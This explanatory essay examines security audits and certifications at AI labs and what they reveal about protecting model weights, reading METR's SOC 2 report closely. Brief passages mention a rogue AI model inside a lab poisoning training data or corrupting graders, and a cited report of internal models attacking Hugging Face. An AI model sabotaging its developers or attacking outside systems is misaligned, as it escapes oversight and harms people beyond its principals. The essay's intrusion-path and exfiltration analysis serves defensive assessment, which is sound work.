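# Security certifications for AI labs, and what private audit reports keep outsiders from knowing about model-weight security

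## Model weights, the people who might steal them, and the words used for audits

In a security audit, an outside firm checks whether a company protects its systems as it says it does. Businesses that sell software to other businesses routinely pay for these audits because customers want some proof before they hand over their data. The companies that develop the most capable AI models, usually called AI labs, do the same, and they list the results on their websites, such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. They seldom publish what the auditor tested or found. At an ordinary software firm, the missing detail mainly affects customers. But an AI lab also holds the weights of its models, and their theft could harm people who have never dealt with the company.

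### What weights are, and why nobody can recall a stolen copy

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights (also called parameters), and predicts the next word. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little, over enormous amounts of text, until the predictions are good. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model.

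RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explains why a thief would target a model's weights first. A rival would need the training data, the methods and the computing time to rebuild them, and training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Using a stolen copy requires only machines to run it on and the model's architecture, the plan for how the calculation combines the numbers, which RAND thinks a thief might work out from the weights. Running the model is cheap by comparison, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) by RAND's 2024 estimate.

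"Theft" is a slightly misleading word for copying a lab's model weights, since the lab still has its files and its service runs as before. The lab may not notice, and there is nothing for the thief to return.

A customer who uses a model through the lab's own service has no access to the weights. Each request goes to the lab's computers, where filters can block it and staff can review the logs. The company can also close the account, or repair or withdraw the model. A thief who runs a copy on other machines avoids all these controls. The copy will still refuse harmful requests, because training built that behavior into the weights, but a thief can soon remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes how people remove refusals from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download,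 by retraining them on harmful examples or undoing the earlier safety training.

Open-weight models are the best evidence available of what would follow a theft, because a stolen copy works the same way as a downloaded one. Hosting sites can delete a published model, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the files can upload them again, and the developer cannot make other people install a fix. A stolen model may well be more dangerous than an open one, because the developer of an open model can test it before release assuming someone will misuse it, while a lab that expects to keep its weights private may rely for much of its protection on filters and monitoring that a stolen copy would lack.

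A stolen copy loses value over time. The same report put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so much of what a thief gains today may soon be free to download. This reduces the theft's commercial value more than its danger, because a few months with an unguarded model is plenty of time to use it in an attack.

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its references point to a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are compatible if one distinguishes leaks from break-ins. Neither gives much reassurance about theft by governments, because many of the national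 security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### How long the copying takes

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. At two bytes per weight, it takes 4.4 hours. Copying a million customer records of a thousand bytes each over the same connection would take eight seconds.

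Because model weights are so large, limiting how fast data can leave a network protects them better than it would protect a customer database. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. At 10 megabits per second, for example, the terabyte above would take a little over nine days to copy out, and somebody might notice in that time. But the limit has to leave room for the lab's ordinary traffic, and a thief can use whatever capacity that traffic doesn't, until somebody responds to an alarm. The thief can also compress the files first, a possibility that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines. A network limit also doesn't stop a thief from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a terabyte fits on one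 the size of a matchbox.

### Losses that are not weight theft

News about AI security often runs several different losses together, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

The most familiar kind of theft is of customer data, such as conversations, documents or payment details. It harms people whom the company can identify and warn, whereas a theft of weights leaves the company with no list of people to warn.

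Research secrets are the methods a lab uses to build its models, including architectures, training recipes and chip designs. RAND considers an architecture harder to protect than weights because it is much smaller, many engineers need to know it, and any one of them can memorise it and leave. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recalls an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. Such documents might save a rival years of research, but the rival would still have to pay to train a model.

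An attacker can also tamper with a model without copying anything. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes how a rogue employee, or a rogue AI model working inside the lab, could poison the data for the next generation of models, or corrupt the training code or the automated graders that judge the results. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because the tampering happens inside the lab, which then ships the damaged model to customers.

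Distillation is the practice that readers most easily mistake for weight theft. An analysis in Just Security defines it as training a "student" model to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher". The distiller sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers and trains the student on them. The teacher's weights never leave the lab, and the student may fall short of the original. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that distillation is also an ordinary technique, which companies and open-source groups legitimately use on other systems.

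The US government objects to distillation that breaches the labs' terms and happens on a huge scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests, many of them routed through resellers that hide who is asking. The first remedies it recommends are spotting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive, and sharing intelligence between companies. A lab could need all three even if its weights were perfectly secure. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also concerned distillation, though its headline doesn't make that clear. RAND counts distillation among the routes to a model's weights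 because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. The distinction between distilling a model and copying its weights still matters because a distiller uses the model as a paying customer, and an audit of who can open the weight files would not catch that.

### Who might try

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by capability. The lowest class is amateurs, including those who try the same attack on thousands of targets. The second is professional hackers who look for easy opportunities, and the third is organised crime, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist groups. The top two classes are state services. The fourth covers the standard operations of the leading services, which can mount more than a hundred of these a year, and the fifth covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority. RAND defines each of its five security levels for model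 weights, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker it should stop.

Insiders are hard to place on a ladder of this kind because they need no great skill, only a job with the right permissions. RAND puts them beside organised crime because defending against either costs about as much, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant risk. In the report that accompanied its May 2025 announcement, Anthropic divided insiders by access. It undertook to protect weights against "basic" insiders, defined as staff without standing or temporary access to the systems that process them. Insiders who had such access, or could request it, counted as "sophisticated", and Anthropic's standard did not promise to stop them or states that target the company specifically. When a lab says it "protects against insiders", it is therefore worth checking how it defines them.

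An attacker can also be an AI model. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's own models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The systems an attacker could pass through

Training infrastructure consists of the computing clusters, code, storage and staff accounts that a lab uses to train and test models. A lab uses model weights in many places, and RAND distinguishes five settings that need protection: the training run; the research environment, where staff modify and experiment on finished models; the lab's internal use of its models; the service offered to the public; and installations at other organisations that run the model themselves.

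A lab's weights are spread most widely when it serves a model to the public. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that a lab serves its models from rented chips and shared data centres in many locations, where the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that a model used only inside a lab is probably no easier to steal than one offered to the public, and possibly harder.

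Attackers rarely begin at the weights. Anthropic's report describes an intrusion in stages. In one plausible case, an employee opens a malicious file, which gives the attacker control of a laptop. The attacker finds login details there for a minor internal tool, then uses a badly configured permission in that tool to get into a more powerful account. That account can read the storage where the weights are, so the attacker starts copying them. The intrusion could equally begin with a corrupted software library from a supplier, an exposed cloud server, or a visitor who plants a device in the office.

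RAND lists 38 ways of attack in nine groups, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to military takeover of the building, and judges that the vast majority have worked in the real world. Some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer sells for $180. Others need only carelessness, such as leaving a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Strong defenses against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another, so a single good result is not enough to judge a lab's security.

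### What auditors mean by their words

According to Anthropic's report, any employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. A rule like this, together with the software that enforces it, is called a control, meaning a specific safeguard that an organisation says it operates.

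An audit checks controls against evidence. To test a rule that a second person must approve access to model weights, an auditor might ask for a list of every grant of access in the past six months, pick 25 and look for the second approval in each. This test can miss violations if the list is incomplete. For example, if a storage system is outside the agreed scope, grants of access to it won't be on the list.

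An attestation is an accountant's formal opinion on statements made by a company's management. In a SOC 2 report, which is an attestation, management describes the company's systems and controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on both the description and the controls. A certification is a certificate from an accredited body (one whose competence another organisation has checked) saying that a company meets a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security management. People in the industry often confuse the two, and Anthropic's own report lists SOC 2 among its "certifications". The confusion matters because an attestation is a long document containing an opinion, not a pass-or-fail result, so a reader who knows only that the report exists does not know what the accountant concluded.

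In a penetration test, the company hires specialists to try to reach the weights without the approvals an auditor looks for. If they succeed, the company knows its defenses can be bypassed. Failure is weaker evidence that the weights are secure, because the testers are a few specialists with a few weeks, while an intelligence service could spend years on an attack.

Assurance is how much confidence a review justifies. It depends on what the reviewers could see, how they tested it, and how free they were to report bad news. The same certificate can therefore justify quite different levels of confidence in two labs.

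### Who needs to know, and who holds the evidence

A bank that builds its customer service on a model has reason to ask how well the lab guards the weights, because a thief who can study them at leisure may find weaknesses to use against the live service. People who never use the model have a stake too, and so do people in other countries: *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes of open-weight models that once the weights are out, the risks spread internationally and irreversibly, and a theft could have the same effect. A government has to think about rival states, and about whether to step in. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that labs face threats from states which no single company can handle alone. The experts they consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most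 important tasks, which suggests that the existing ones do not settle the matter. (Several of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, as the paper discloses.)

The bank, the bystander and the government all have to judge how safe the weights are, but the lab holds almost all the evidence they would want to see, including the access logs, the full audit reports, the penetration test results and the list of known weaknesses. RAND accepts that a company cannot responsibly publish all of it, since a detailed account of the defences would help an attacker. It also warns that one security team's peculiar view of the threats can have consequences far beyond the company. Outsiders have to rely on partial information, such as press reports. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), for example, relays a Financial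 Times report in which two unnamed people placed both labs at or just below the third of RAND's five levels.

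## How a SOC 2 audit works, read through one published report

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Labs give it access to unreleased models, so it has to convince them that it can keep information confidential. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* is part of that effort. An accounting firm, Insight Assurance of Tampa, Florida, examined the software METR runs its tests on and signed the report in December 2025. METR put all 40 pages online, although the auditor intended them only for METR, its partners and a few other parties.

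METR is an evaluator, and its report contains nothing about any lab's security. But a lab's SOC 2 auditor follows the same steps under the same professional standards and produces a report with much the same layout.

### What management decides before the audit

Before an accountant tests anything, management picks the system, describes it in writing, chooses the kinds of protection the audit will cover, lists the company's controls, and signs a statement that the description is accurate and the controls are adequate. The auditor then gives an opinion on the same points. According to a table appended to Blanco and Best's written statement (2022) on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, a SOC 2 auditor generally examines a system that provides a service, whereas a less familiar examination, SOC for Cybersecurity, generally covers the whole organisation. When a company "has a SOC 2", the first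 thing to find out is therefore which system was examined.

METR chose to have its Production Inspect Action Platform audited. Staff submit a test to the platform, which runs it in a closed-off environment, passes requests to the AI model through a relay called Middleman, stores the logs and displays the results in a web viewer. METR included these parts in the audit, along with the tools that deploy new code, store passwords and keys, and raise alerts. It left out non-production accounts, developer sandboxes where staff try things out, and anything that supports the service only "indirectly". It did not list what "indirectly" covers.

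The system boundary separates what the auditor examines from what the auditor ignores. METR had ordinary reasons to put sandboxes outside it. Developers change them constantly, and requiring the approvals that suit a production system would make them useless for experiments. The exclusion is harmless as long as nothing valuable ends up in a sandbox, but the auditor doesn't check whether anything does.

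An incident in March 2026 shows how something valuable can end up outside the boundary (METR, 2026). A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held a key to METR's account for publicly available models. The researcher's web app, built with AI-written code, had a flaw that silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for the key, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR believes the attacker reached no sensitive information, and has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it does not control. A researcher's personal machine appears to lie outside the boundary in the SOC 2 report, so even a very thorough audit of the platform would probably have missed the problem.

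### The part that belongs to Amazon

METR's platform runs on computers owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), and METR cannot inspect the locks on Amazon's data centres. The accounting firm Schneider Downs describes two options for a company in this position. Under the inclusive method, the description covers the supplier's services and the auditor examines them too. Under the carve-out method, which METR used, the auditor leaves them out.

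METR assumes in its report that Amazon guards the buildings and destroys old hardware. Insight Assurance did not evaluate either control, and wrote that its opinion on METR's controls holds only if Amazon applied the ones METR assumed. METR commits to reviewing Amazon's own SOC 2 report every year. A lab that wanted to check Amazon's controls would have to read that report too.

According to one sentence in METR's description, Amazon is responsible for "designing and configuring" METR's system within the cloud. This would be odd, because cloud customers normally configure their own accounts, and the list of assumed controls doesn't mention it. QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026) has a similar passage that gives the job to QuesTek, a materials-science software company, and bears the name of the same audit firm. METR's wording may just be a drafting slip,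 but a badly configured cloud account is an easy way in for an attacker, so a lab would do well to ask METR who configures its account.

### From general criteria to particular controls

The auditor needs something to judge the controls against. For SOC 2 this is the trust services criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes. In AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), the institute sorts them into five categories:

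- Security is protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage.
- Availability means that people can use the system when they need it.
- Processing integrity means that the system does its work completely, accurately and on time.
- Confidentiality covers information that the company has to restrict, such as trade secrets, from the moment it arrives until its disposal.
- Privacy covers personal information only.

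Management chooses the categories, but it cannot really avoid security, because the other four categories all build on the security criteria. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes a SOC 2 report as covering security and "optionally" the rest. METR chose security alone. A lab might have expected confidentiality as well, since it needs METR to keep its secrets. METR does list controls for encrypting and disposing of confidential data, but the auditor did not apply the extra criteria for the confidentiality category.

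METR's report contains 33 security criteria. Seventeen come from a general framework for running a well-controlled business and concern things like ethics, the board of directors and hiring. The other sixteen are closer to what most people think of as security: who gets access, how the company monitors its systems, how it changes its software, and how it handles risks from suppliers. One of these, CC6.2, is that the organisation authorises users before giving them credentials and removes the credentials when those users should no longer have access.

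The criterion sets no deadline for removing access. The AICPA adds "points of focus", characteristics that management and the auditor may want to consider, but the auditor does not have to assess whether the company has addressed each one. In 2022 the AICPA revised these points but did not change the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). The company has to turn each criterion into specific controls, and the auditor judges whether they are good enough for the company to keep its own commitments to customers. Two companies can therefore satisfy CC6.2 with quite different rules.

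One of METR's controls for CC6.2 is that the company "conducts access reviews on a quarterly basis for the in-scope system components", which means that every three months somebody checks who can get into the platform and whether they still should. Another is that METR "completes termination checklists to ensure that access is revoked for terminated employees within SLAs". "SLAs" here means deadlines, which METR sets at three days elsewhere in the report. Under a different criterion, on responding to incidents, one control is that the company "tests its Incident Response Plan at least annually."

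The report has 144 numbered entries of this kind but only about 65 different controls, because METR uses many of them to meet more than one criterion. Vulnerability scanning, for example, appears eight times. This reuse is legitimate, since one safeguard can serve several purposes, but it makes the length of the list a poor guide to how much protection there is. The entries also vary in how much they commit METR to. Whether a quarterly review took place is a yes-or-no question, but it is harder to say what would count as a breach of "System access restricted to authorized access only."

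A company's actual practice can be stricter than its controls. METR's login control lists methods joined by "and/or", including passwords, a second factor and cryptographic keys. METR's post on how it protects confidential information describes a stricter rule (METR, 2026). Its central login system accepts only FIDO2, a standard that resists fake login pages, and most services also accept only devices that METR has approved. The auditor's opinion is about the looser wording. If METR went back to passwords with a code from a phone, the control in the report would still describe what it did.

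### What the auditor concluded

To form an opinion, Insight Assurance had to understand the platform, consider where the description might be wrong or the controls badly designed, and gather evidence on both. It concluded that METR's description presents the platform as METR had designed and implemented it on 1 August 2025. It also concluded that the controls, as designed on that date, would give "reasonable assurance" that METR would meet its commitments if they operated effectively and Amazon applied the controls expected of it.

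That proviso about operating effectively makes this a Type 1 report. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date. For the leavers' checklist, the auditor considers whether a checklist with a three-day deadline would be adequate if people followed it. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor also tests how the controls worked over a period, including whether people at METR followed the checklist when somebody left. The AICPA specifies that a Type 1 report contains no opinion on how the controls operated and no tests of their operation.

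Both of Insight Assurance's conclusions about METR are "unqualified", or clean, meaning that it attached no reservations. The terms for less favourable conclusions come from financial auditing. *AS 3105*, a standard from the US audit regulator for audits of financial statements, defines a qualified opinion as favourable "except for" some stated matter, and an adverse opinion as a finding that the statements are not fair. CPA Exams Mastery, a study site for accountants, applies the same vocabulary to SOC 2. For example, a company would still "have a SOC 2 report" if its auditor concluded that its controls were suitably designed except that nobody was responsible for removing former employees' access.

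The auditor signed the report four and a half months after the date it examined. The AICPA's rules for the description, which the accounting firm Plante Moran (2019) summarises, require a company to disclose certain security incidents, and METR stated that no significant ones had affected its services since August. METR also reported that its main internal service had changed from an older platform, Vivaria, to Inspect Action. The auditor examined Inspect Action, but METR's staff may still have been doing much of their work on Vivaria on the examined date.

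Reports also go out of date. An AICPA notice in Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) lets a company display the SOC logo for only twelve months after the date of its report. By December 2026, METR's snapshot of its controls was sixteen months old, and METR had since hired a security lead, shut down some older systems and separated its public applications from its internal ones.

### What a lab learns from METR's report

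Suppose a lab is deciding whether to let METR test an unreleased model. METR mainly needs a key that lets it send requests to the model, so a thief who broke into METR would be more likely to gain use of the model, or secrets about it, than a copy of its weights. That could still be serious, because METR sometimes has access to models without their usual safeguards.

The lab learns from the report that METR classes the performance, identity and even existence of unreleased models as sensitive data from collaborators, and promises to protect it at least as carefully as its own contracts and salary records. The lab also learns that METR aims to install critical security patches within three days and others within seven, and that changes to the platform need approval from someone other than the person who made them. The report lists the main outside services METR depends on, including Slack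 and GitHub, and contains an accounting firm's opinion that the design of METR's controls is sound. These details help the lab decide what else to ask METR.

The report contains very little about the safeguards that matter most for keeping a model secret. METR mentions code names, information silos within teams, short data retention and an extra layer of encryption, but only as "examples of methods that have been used". None of them appears in the 144 numbered entries. METR's post on confidential information is much more specific. Each unreleased model gets an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers working on its evaluation can see its output. They work on a secret copy of the code that their colleagues cannot open. The lab has only METR's own account as evidence for these details.

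The report also contains no results. METR commits to regular penetration tests, but the report doesn't include what the testers broke into or how long the repairs took. It also doesn't list known weaknesses or show how often METR met its own deadlines.

In May 2026 METR had a second incident, this time closer to the audited system. It had accidentally let the public query a database through its transcript viewer, a site for reading records of tests. The tool was supposed to return only public data, but a bug allowed access to unpublished results. The database also contained some data from sensitive models, which it was not supposed to hold. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had been probing METR's systems at the time, and their probing had incidentally reached this tool, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken anything.

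This happened nine months after the date in the SOC 2 report, so it doesn't show that the auditor was wrong. METR's listed controls include testing and reviewing changes before they go live, and separating parts of the network to protect customer data. Either METR's staff didn't follow these controls this time, or they followed them and the mistakes got through anyway. A lab would want to know which it was, and how often such things happen, but it can't learn either from a Type 1 report.

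### What a Type 2 report adds

In a Type 2 examination, the auditor tests the controls over a period of months. Fragment's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025), from a software company, covers three months, and QuesTek's covers a year. Fragment's auditor asked staff questions, watched them work, inspected documents, and carried out controls again to see whether the results were the same. Beside each control, the auditor recorded the test and its result, usually "No exceptions noted."

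Some of these tests are more thorough than others. To check that managers review their staff's performance every year, the auditor looked at completed reviews for a sample of employees. To check that Fragment disciplines people who break its code of conduct, the auditor read the code and the personnel policy, which shows that Fragment has a rule but not what it does when somebody breaks it.

In several places the auditor wrote "No testing performed." Fragment had hired nobody during the three-month period, so there were no new background checks to examine. It had carried out its yearly risk assessment, staff training and supplier review in January, before the period began on 10 February. Somebody who knows only that Fragment has a Type 2 report might well assume that an accountant had checked all of these things. A full-year period, like QuesTek's, is much more likely to include each yearly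 task.

When a control did not work as described, the auditor records an exception, for example if a company promises to remove a departing employee's access within three days but one person kept it for ten. An exception does not automatically lead to a qualified opinion, because the auditor weighs how much the failure matters. QuesTek's report has a clean opinion and also a section in which management responds to "the noted exceptions". The auditor did not check those responses and gives no opinion on them. A lab that announces a clean opinion may therefore still have had failures, and only someone with the full report can see what they were.

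A company can make the stronger claim that its audit found no exceptions. *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reports an audit "completed with no exceptions identified". How much this proves depends partly on how many cases the auditor checked.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a company approved access to a sensitive system 2,000 times last year, and its rules require a second person to sign each approval. The auditor picks 25 of these approvals at random and finds the second signature on all of them.

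If a fraction *p* of the approvals lack the signature, the chance that one randomly chosen approval has it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 25 have it is very nearly (1 − *p*)^25. If 20 of the 2,000 approvals lack the signature, or 1%, the auditor would see a perfect sample about 78% of the time (0.99^25 ≈ 0.78). If 5% lack it, the auditor would still see a perfect sample about 28% of the time.

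Auditors usually reverse the calculation and ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean sample became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of less than 5%, the upper limit for 25 cases is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11.3%. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, from an accounting textbook, lists the same figure and credits the AICPA's guide to audit sampling. The true rate may well be zero, but 25 clean cases cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that one approval in ten broke the rule. If the auditor finds one faulty approval among the 25, the limit rises to 17.7%.

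Larger samples give tighter limits, though the improvement is slow:

| Cases tested, with no failure found | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean sample if 1% of cases fail |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |

These numbers are illustrations, because sample sizes vary and the accounting firms I could compare use different rules of thumb.

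KirkpatrickPrice usually samples 10% of the cases, with a minimum of three and a maximum of 30, according to its *Understanding Your SOC 1 Report*, which covers the related audit of controls over financial reporting. Linford & Co, which performs SOC 2 audits, considers the number of cases, how risky the control is and how many failures would be acceptable when choosing a sample size. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), a US government guide for a different kind of audit, sets minimum samples of 25, 35, 50 or 65 for populations over 200, depending on the confidence the auditor wants and the failure rate they can tolerate. Fragment's auditor refers to "a sample of active employees" without giving a number, so even a reader with the full report can't do the arithmetic for that test.

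Sampling can also miss frequent failures at a small organisation. METR has about 30 staff, and perhaps only a few leave each year. Suppose ten people left a company, and it missed its deadline for five of them. An auditor who checked three of the ten at random would find nothing wrong one time in twelve. Checking all ten would take little longer and would reveal the missed deadlines.

Even a large sample can't make up for an incomplete list, so HUD OIG tells its auditors to confirm that the list is complete before they start, for example by comparing it with other records. The AICPA has proposed stricter rules on evidence and assessing fraud risk, which could affect SOC 2 audits. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026), the proposals were not final in August 2026 and would apply only to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

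Some controls can be tested without a large sample. If software refuses every request that lacks a second approval, the auditor can inspect the setting, try a request that should fail, and check that nobody changed the setting during the audit period. This can be better evidence than 300 signatures, provided there is no other way into the system. Sampling matters most for controls that depend on people remembering to do something. It works well for checking whether they usually do it, but is much less suited to finding a single improper approval among 2,000, and one may be enough for a thief to copy a model's weights.

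## Other certificates, and which ones the AI labs hold

Labs with a SOC 2 report usually list other certifications too. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists SOC 2 with ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, 27701 and 42001, PCI DSS, and CSA STAR Level 1. Several of these have little to do with model weights. PCI DSS is the card industry's standard for handling payments, ISO 27017 and 27018 add guidance for cloud services and the personal data in them, and ISO 27701 covers privacy. ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and STAR are more relevant, as is FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for cloud services that its agencies use.

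### ISO/IEC 27001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write this standard but leave certification to accredited private firms. When Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO 42001 certificate, for example, it named Schellman Compliance as the certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as Schellman's accreditor.

ISO 27001 sets out how to run an information-security management system, a continuing process for managing security. The company first decides which parts of its business the process will cover. It then identifies what could go wrong there, judges how likely and how harmful each event would be, decides which risks to reduce and which to accept, and chooses controls. It must then check its own work through internal audits and management reviews, and correct any failings. Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard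 set out these duties. An annex lists 93 possible controls, which Safeture's *Trust and Compliance Program* groups under four themes: organisational, people, physical and technological.

A company doesn't have to adopt all 93 controls. Its statement of applicability lists the controls it has chosen and gives reasons for including or leaving out those in the annex. Safeture reports implementing all of them. The *Trust Center* of Holistic AI, which sells tools for governing AI, lists 92 as implemented. Holistic AI also reports that its 2026 certification audit found no "nonconformities", or failures to meet a requirement. A company with minor nonconformities can still get the certificate if it has an acceptable plan to fix them.

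The certificate itself is short. EY CertifyPoint (2026), a certifier in the Ernst & Young group, reissued a two-page one to Google. It concerns quality management, under a different ISO standard, but the form is typical. The first page gives the verdict and the dates. The certificate runs from June 2024 to June 2027, with surveillance audits in between. The second page gives the scope, which is software development, deployment and customer support for enterprise customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace. Neither page lists any tests or results. EY CertifyPoint adds in the small print that its assessors work from samples, so the certificate is no guarantee of how well the certified company performs.

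An ISO 27001 certificate also has to be read together with its statement of applicability. The certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued for Google's advertising business refers to a statement dated 3 January 2025. Google has had separate certificates for different parts of the company. EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued another for the infrastructure that Google's products share, which was valid until May 2024. The claim that "Google is ISO 27001 certified" therefore means very little unless one knows which certificate it refers to.

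Suppose a lab requires a second person to approve every grant of access to its weights. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor would test a sample of the approvals. An ISO 27001 auditor would mainly check whether the lab had identified weight theft as a risk, chosen this control in response, put somebody in charge of it and confirmed that it was working. The ISO auditor may well look at some approvals too, but an outsider sees only that the lab passed. The lab also decides how much risk is acceptable, so it could still qualify for the certificate if its management documented its reasons for accepting the risk of theft by a foreign intelligence service.

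### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 as an AI counterpart to ISO/IEC 27001, its information-security standard. It covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their possible effects on people, tests and monitors them, and informs users. Security is one topic among many. The same kinds of firm issue certificates for both standards.

An ISO 42001 certifier can confirm that Google has a procedure for identifying and handling Gemini's risks, which is useful to know, without judging whether Google handled any particular risk well. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls" and offers a framework and a checklist. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says ISO 42001 "demonstrates the management system exists". Labs tend to describe the standard more generously.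 Google (2024) announced that it "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly", which is less accurate than Google Cloud's description.

### FedRAMP

FedRAMP stands for the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Under the traditional procedure, a cloud company has to implement controls that the government has selected from a federal catalogue, NIST SP 800-53. An independent assessor tests them, and a government official reads the results and decides whether to authorise the service. The company then has to keep reporting on its weaknesses and repairs. There are three levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach would do to the government's work, and each higher level requires more controls.

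FedRAMP is the most demanding of the schemes described here. The company can't drop a control just because it has decided to accept the risk, and the assessor tests the safeguards as well as checking the paperwork. The official who decides whether to approve the service works for the customer, not the seller.

However, FedRAMP is meant to protect federal information, and each authorisation covers one service. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists Low and Moderate authorisations for the government versions of ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which developers send requests to a model. The API authorisation covers only "supported methods and models via the designated government endpoint". Google reports a High authorisation for Gemini in Workspace, its office software. If the same model also runs on a lab's ordinary service, a thief can target whichever copy of the weights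 is easier to reach.

States have similar schemes. Claude has held Level 2 certification under Texas's program, TX-RAMP, since April 2026 (Texas Department of Information Resources, *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification*, 2026). OpenAI lists the same level for its two government products.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls and registry

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is an industry body that publishes lists of controls and runs STAR, a public registry of companies that have assessed themselves against those lists or had someone else do it. It has written more about AI models than any other organisation in this section. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a list of 247 controls in 18 groups, including a Model Security group with 13 controls.

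Bregkou includes the protection of weights among the subjects of that group, but none of the 13 controls is specifically about keeping the weights secret. Three concern documentation. Two others, comparing checksums and signing models cryptographically, can reveal that weights have been altered but not that they have been copied, because copying leaves the checksum and signature unchanged. The material most relevant to theft is elsewhere in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). An auditor should verify that the company's logs record access to model weights, that it monitors for attempts to copy a model out, and that records of physical entry identify access to AI chips. The auditor should also obtain the company's existing SOC 2 and ISO reports and confirm that "model training environments, data pipelines, and deployment infrastructure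 are within audit scope", which an outsider would also like to know about a lab.

Bregkou also compares the matrix with other standards. ISO 42001 fully matches 145 of the 247 controls, partly matches 97 and has no counterpart for the other five. But Bregkou explains that ISO 42001 contains high-level objectives, while the matrix specifies how to meet them. AIUC-1, a newer certification for AI agents, has no counterpart for 104 of the controls. It deliberately leaves 97 of those, including controls on physical security, staff and devices, to standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, so an AIUC-1 certificate is no substitute for the older ones.

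How much a STAR listing proves depends on its level. For Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls, and the registry publishes the answers. Cloud services and AI have separate questionnaires, and the AI one has 320 questions. Level 2 involves a third-party audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* page.

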